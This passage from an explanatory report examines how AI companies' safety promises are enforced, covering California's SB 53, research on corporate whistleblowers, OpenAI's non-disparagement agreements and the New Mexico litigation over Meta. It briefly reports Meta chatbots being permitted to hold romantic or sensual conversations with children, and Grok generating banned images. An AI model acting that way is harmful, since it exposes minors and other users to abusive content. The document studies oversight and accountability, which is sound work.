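In both cases, outsiders could check at least part of what the law required. Anyone can see whether a framework is online, and users can find out whether Grok will still make a banned picture. Forcing an unwilling company to test a model well is much harder. Suppose SB 53 applied to the company run by Varga, the imaginary chief executive who complained that the safety team was always late. Varga could publish a framework on time, have someone sign every test report and still let the ten-day test shrink to six. Unless the framework specified ten days, the company would probably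 have broken no promise that a court could enforce.

Legal pressure can also work through executives, as it may have done at Cruise after California suspended the company's permits. Executives can respond to this pressure without caring about safety for its own sake, but only if they think officials are likely to notice a breach. The unresolved dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gave them little reason to think so.

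### Whether companies respond by promising less

Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Gallagher reports that shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it. The framework set out tiers of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. It was much less detailed than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which remained voluntary. Because the legally binding framework required so little, an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it.

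This is good evidence that legal liability can make a company's binding promises weaker, though it covers only one company and comes from a critic of that company. It does not show that SB 53 caused Anthropic to drop its pause commitment in February 2026, because Karnofsky had begun pushing for that change a year earlier, before the law passed. Keeping the voluntary promises in a separate document may even have helped preserve some of them, since Anthropic's lawyers would have had more reason to cut them if breaking each one could lead to a $1 million fine. Officials could still use consumer-protection law if Anthropic misled people about following the voluntary policy, because it is a public statement about safety.

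Gallagher would stop companies from writing the standards that officials then enforce. In American accounting, an independent board of experts writes the rules, and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

The policy writer Dean Ball argues that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to specify the best standards. That is a good argument against writing a particular biology test into law, but a weaker one against requiring companies to finish their tests before any customer gets access, or to disclose publicly when they exceed their own limits. Neither rule depends on which tests are best. xAI would have broken the disclosure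 rule when it released Grok Code Fast 1.

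## Employees, court documents and the press

Officials can sue a company that breaks its promises, but little of what they routinely receive shows how its executives discuss those promises in private. SB 53 entitles California to incident reports and risk assessments, and an auditor would expect test reports, board minutes and signed approvals. Suppose Varga, the imaginary chief executive, stops a tester in a corridor and asks for the results of a ten-day test by Friday. No form requires the company to report conversations like this. Varga hasn't granted an exception to the safety framework, so the list of exceptions stays empty. When the tester's manager later writes a shorter test plan, the manager will probably give a technical reason for the change.

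An email would leave a record, but an auditor would have to know it existed and ask for it, and the company might refuse. Often only the people involved can reveal such an exchange. Murati's testimony revealed her dispute with Altman to the public, and messages seen by The New York Times revealed how OpenAI executives replied to two worried employees.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Research on financial scandals gives some idea of who uncovers what executives want to hide. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started from shareholder lawsuits and dropped weak ones, such as those courts had dismissed. They then read about 800 news articles on each case to identify who first revealed the problem.

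In 64 cases it was the company itself, usually after a change of managers or during a financial crisis. The other 152 came to light through outsiders or individual employees:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |

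Financial analysts, shareholders and lawyers exposed most of the other frauds. Employees found about as many as auditors and the SEC combined. Dyck and colleagues quote the head of a large accounting firm, who said that auditors vouch for a company's financial statements "based on information that the company itself provides".

The employees' true share may be higher, because the researchers could credit only the sources they could identify. If an employee secretly tipped off a reporter, the press would get the credit.

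Employees come across evidence of fraud in their ordinary work, but money also seems to affect whether they expose it. Someone who exposes fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

However, 82% of the employees who spoke up and gave their names alleged that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Auditors also had reason to keep quiet. Half of those who exposed a fraud soon lost the client, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came out some other way.

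After the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, auditors' share of detections rose from 6% to 24%. Dyck and colleagues link this to an October 2002 auditing standard that gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, though the scandals must also have made auditors more careful. They found no evidence that new legal protections for employees had any effect. The data end in 2004, soon after those protections began, but the result is still discouraging for laws that offer only protection.

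### How much stays hidden

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many frauds are never exposed, which a study of exposed frauds alone cannot show. It uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. About a fifth of large listed companies were Andersen clients in 2001. After the Enron scandal broke, they faced suspicious reporters and investors and had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to look for old problems. The paper compares how often frauds that began before the scandal broke came to light at Andersen's former clients and at other companies.

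Suppose extra scrutiny exposed fraud at 6% of Andersen's former clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposed it at 2% of other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, ordinary scrutiny would have caught at most a third of it. The best estimate from the real data was about a third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The true share could be lower, because even the extra scrutiny would have missed some frauds. It could be higher if Andersen's clients were unusually dishonest, though earlier studies found no sign of that. The researchers also use "fraud" loosely, since the companies settled these cases before any court could rule on intent.

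Accounting fraud leaves figures that a new auditor can check, but a remark that persuades a tester to hurry leaves much less evidence, so outsiders probably hear about an even smaller share of such remarks than of frauds. This is a good reason not to rank AI companies by the number of embarrassing stories about their executives. OpenAI's leaders may look worse than Google DeepMind's partly because more of their former colleagues have talked, some of them under oath.

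### Thirty people who spoke up

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what would encourage people to report AI companies that break the rules. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and researched most of them for 90 to 180 minutes each. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries.

At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported. Half first raised the problem internally, but at least 83% eventually reported it outside the organisation. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation (the facts were unclear in some cases), and at least four people received death threats.

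Beri and Baker found signs of a moral motive in 26 cases, a grudge in ten and a financial motive in eight. At least six people must therefore have had both a moral motive and a grudge. A company that calls its critic disgruntled may be right about that and still have done what the critic describes. Motives are hard to establish, and whistleblowers have an incentive to present themselves as principled. The researchers tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case and recording a motive as unclear when the evidence was weak.

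They make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive tips about AI companies. The office should pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty. The SEC pays 10% to 30%, and the office should perhaps pay more because AI staff may be giving up lucrative careers. It should accept anonymous tips and advise people who aren't sure whether what they saw was a violation. The law should ban retaliation. The office would also need enough staff, since the SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to only 47 people. The case for rewards comes mostly from other research, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a process that could have paid them.

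Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample includes only people who spoke up and succeeded. At least 43% of them reported wrongdoing despite fearing retaliation, but employees who kept quiet out of fear are missing, so the study probably understates how much fear matters. To find out why some employees speak up and others don't, researchers would need to compare whistleblowers with colleagues who knew the same facts and said nothing. The lists also favour famous cases, which may explain why only four of the 30 sought anonymity.

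### Meta's chatbot rules for minors

In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules on what its chatbots could say allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The rules ran to more than 200 pages and were separate from Meta's framework for catastrophic risks. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules, according to *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), Dawn's reprint of the Reuters report.

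Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. The company declined to provide the revised document.

More evidence came from a lawsuit that began before the chatbots existed. In 2023, New Mexico investigators set up a social media profile for a fictitious teenage girl, according to Fortune (2026), and that December the state sued Meta over child safety on its platforms. Each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant internal documents from the other. In January 2026, the state's filings made public some of Meta's messages about the chatbots. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking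 chatbots for minors* (2026) describes them.

Two years earlier, Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, had objected to letting adults create romantic chatbots that portrayed minors. The global safety head agreed that staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, thought the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise.

The messages give a mixed picture of what Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted. In February 2024 an employee wrote that Zuckerberg thought Meta should block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers, and should stop adults from having romantic conversations with chatbots that portrayed minors. But a summary of a meeting that month records that he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March another employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that leaders of the AI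 group had refused, "stating Mark decision".

Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking" and said even these documents showed Zuckerberg ordering limits on explicit chatbots. The first message supports him, but it isn't evidence against the claim about parental controls. According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, Meta said it had announced plans for such controls the previous October and had now paused teenagers' access to its AI characters until the controls were ready.

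Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages in the filing. The remark about parental controls is an employee's account of what managers said he had decided, and managers sometimes cite a chief executive's wishes to end an argument. But staff who believed them had a reason to stop asking, whether or not he had made that decision. The messages are therefore better evidence of the signal staff received from leadership than of what Zuckerberg intended.

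### What the courts decided

The jury trial of New Mexico's case against Meta ran from 2 February to 24 March 2026 (New Mexico Courts, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $375 million (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*, 2026). The violations included false statements by Meta about children's safety online (JURIST, *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law*, 2026).

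In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance. He ordered it to pay another $567 million and to introduce new safeguards for minors in New Mexico, including restrictions on AI chatbots. Meta has no deadline for introducing them and said it would appeal, according to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026). KANW (2026) reported that the attorney general expected the appeal to take "months, if not years". Neither decision is known to have settled who was responsible for the chatbot rules.

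A separate New Mexico case, which did not involve chatbots, shows that a court can rule on intent. The jury found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times about data privacy and other matters, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. In October a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, according to Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026).

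### A written rule that allowed the conduct

Meta's internal rules for its chatbots were loose enough that a chatbot could flirt with a child without breaking them. A compliance review that checked only against those rules would have passed that behavior. This differs from the usual form of decoupling, in which the written rule is strict and practice is looser.

The gap was between the internal standards and what Meta said its policies were. If Stone was right that those policies prohibited sexualised role play with minors, Meta had two conflicting sets of rules, and the people who built and trained the chatbots had the permissive one. This is still a form of decoupling, although here the rules for daily work were also written down. An outsider with both documents could easily have found the conflict, but Meta kept the standards confidential. The software developer Willison (2025) found this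 secrecy understandable but frustrating, because such documents are among the best guides to how a company expects its chatbots to behave.

Meta's safety staff had been arguing about minors and romantic chatbots since January 2024, so the company had not overlooked the subject. Stone could still be right that the passages were mistakes, since the people who approved such a long document may not have read every example.

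Reuters did not report that Zuckerberg had approved or seen the passages. If his reported wish for fewer restrictions did influence the standards, leadership affected their content rather than their enforcement, and he would not have needed to ask staff to ignore a stricter rule.

### Agreements to keep quiet

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was worth more than their salaries. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth.

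Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, so they don't prove that he wanted to silence anyone. Within days of the first report, OpenAI dropped the threat to equity and released most former employees from their promises.

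A threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. Nobody can tell how many former employees would have spoken out before May 2024 without these agreements, which is another reason to be careful about treating silence as approval.

### Who the law protects

A month after the Vox report, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks from AI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity". Many safety policies were voluntary, so someone who reported that a company had ignored its own policy might not have been reporting anything illegal.

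*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, named whistleblower protections as a key way to make AI companies more transparent. SB 53, which followed three months later, protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken SB 53 itself, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They don't have to show that the danger is illegal. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague who can investigate.

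Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. They must brief officers and directors every quarter but need not include anyone a report accuses, which is useful if the report is about the chief executive.

These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an assistant who sees the chief executive's email may not qualify. They do not cover disclosures to newspapers. A catastrophic risk under SB 53 involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so complaints about Meta's chatbot rules would probably fall outside that definition. Varga's tester might also struggle to show that one request to hurry created a specific danger.

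A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover current and former employees and contractors. It would protect reports that a company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company had broken no law. It would also stop companies from using contracts to remove these rights.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers a reward, although the fraud research found more evidence for rewards than for protection. Even a reward tied to SB 53's penalties might not be enough. At the SEC's top rate of 30%, the maximum fine of $1 million per violation would yield $300,000, which is less than many AI researchers could lose by damaging their careers.

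### Late evidence from people with a stake

Testimony, leaks and court documents can show what executives knew and wanted, which a system card almost never does. But this evidence tends to become public late. Meta's safety staff objected to romantic chatbots in January 2024, but the public didn't see their objections until two years later. If a model helped people make biological weapons, a delay like that could be disastrous.

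The press got faster results than the courts in this case. Meta removed the worst passages from its rules once Reuters had asked about them, while the judge's order came a year later. The removal came slightly before Reuters made the rules public, although Senator Edward Markey's office complained in a letter that Meta had not revised them until then. Biedscheid also declined to restrict features such as infinite scrolling, partly because restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage to competitors that use them too. A court that hears one company's case at a time is poorly placed to change an industry-wide practice.

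These channels also depend on individuals. If a company's staff are loyal, well paid or frightened, outsiders may learn nothing, no matter how its executives behave. Staff who do talk may have grievances, and a litigant will publish the messages that help its case. New Mexico, for example, had no reason to emphasise the message in which Zuckerberg reportedly asked for limits.

Messages written at the time are usually more reliable than later recollections, and a complete exchange is more reliable than an extract. The other side's response also helps. Stone disputed New Mexico's interpretation of Meta's messages but relied on the same messages to defend Zuckerberg, so there is little reason to doubt that they are genuine. To settle what they mean, an outsider would need to read the rest of the exchanges and question the people who wrote them.
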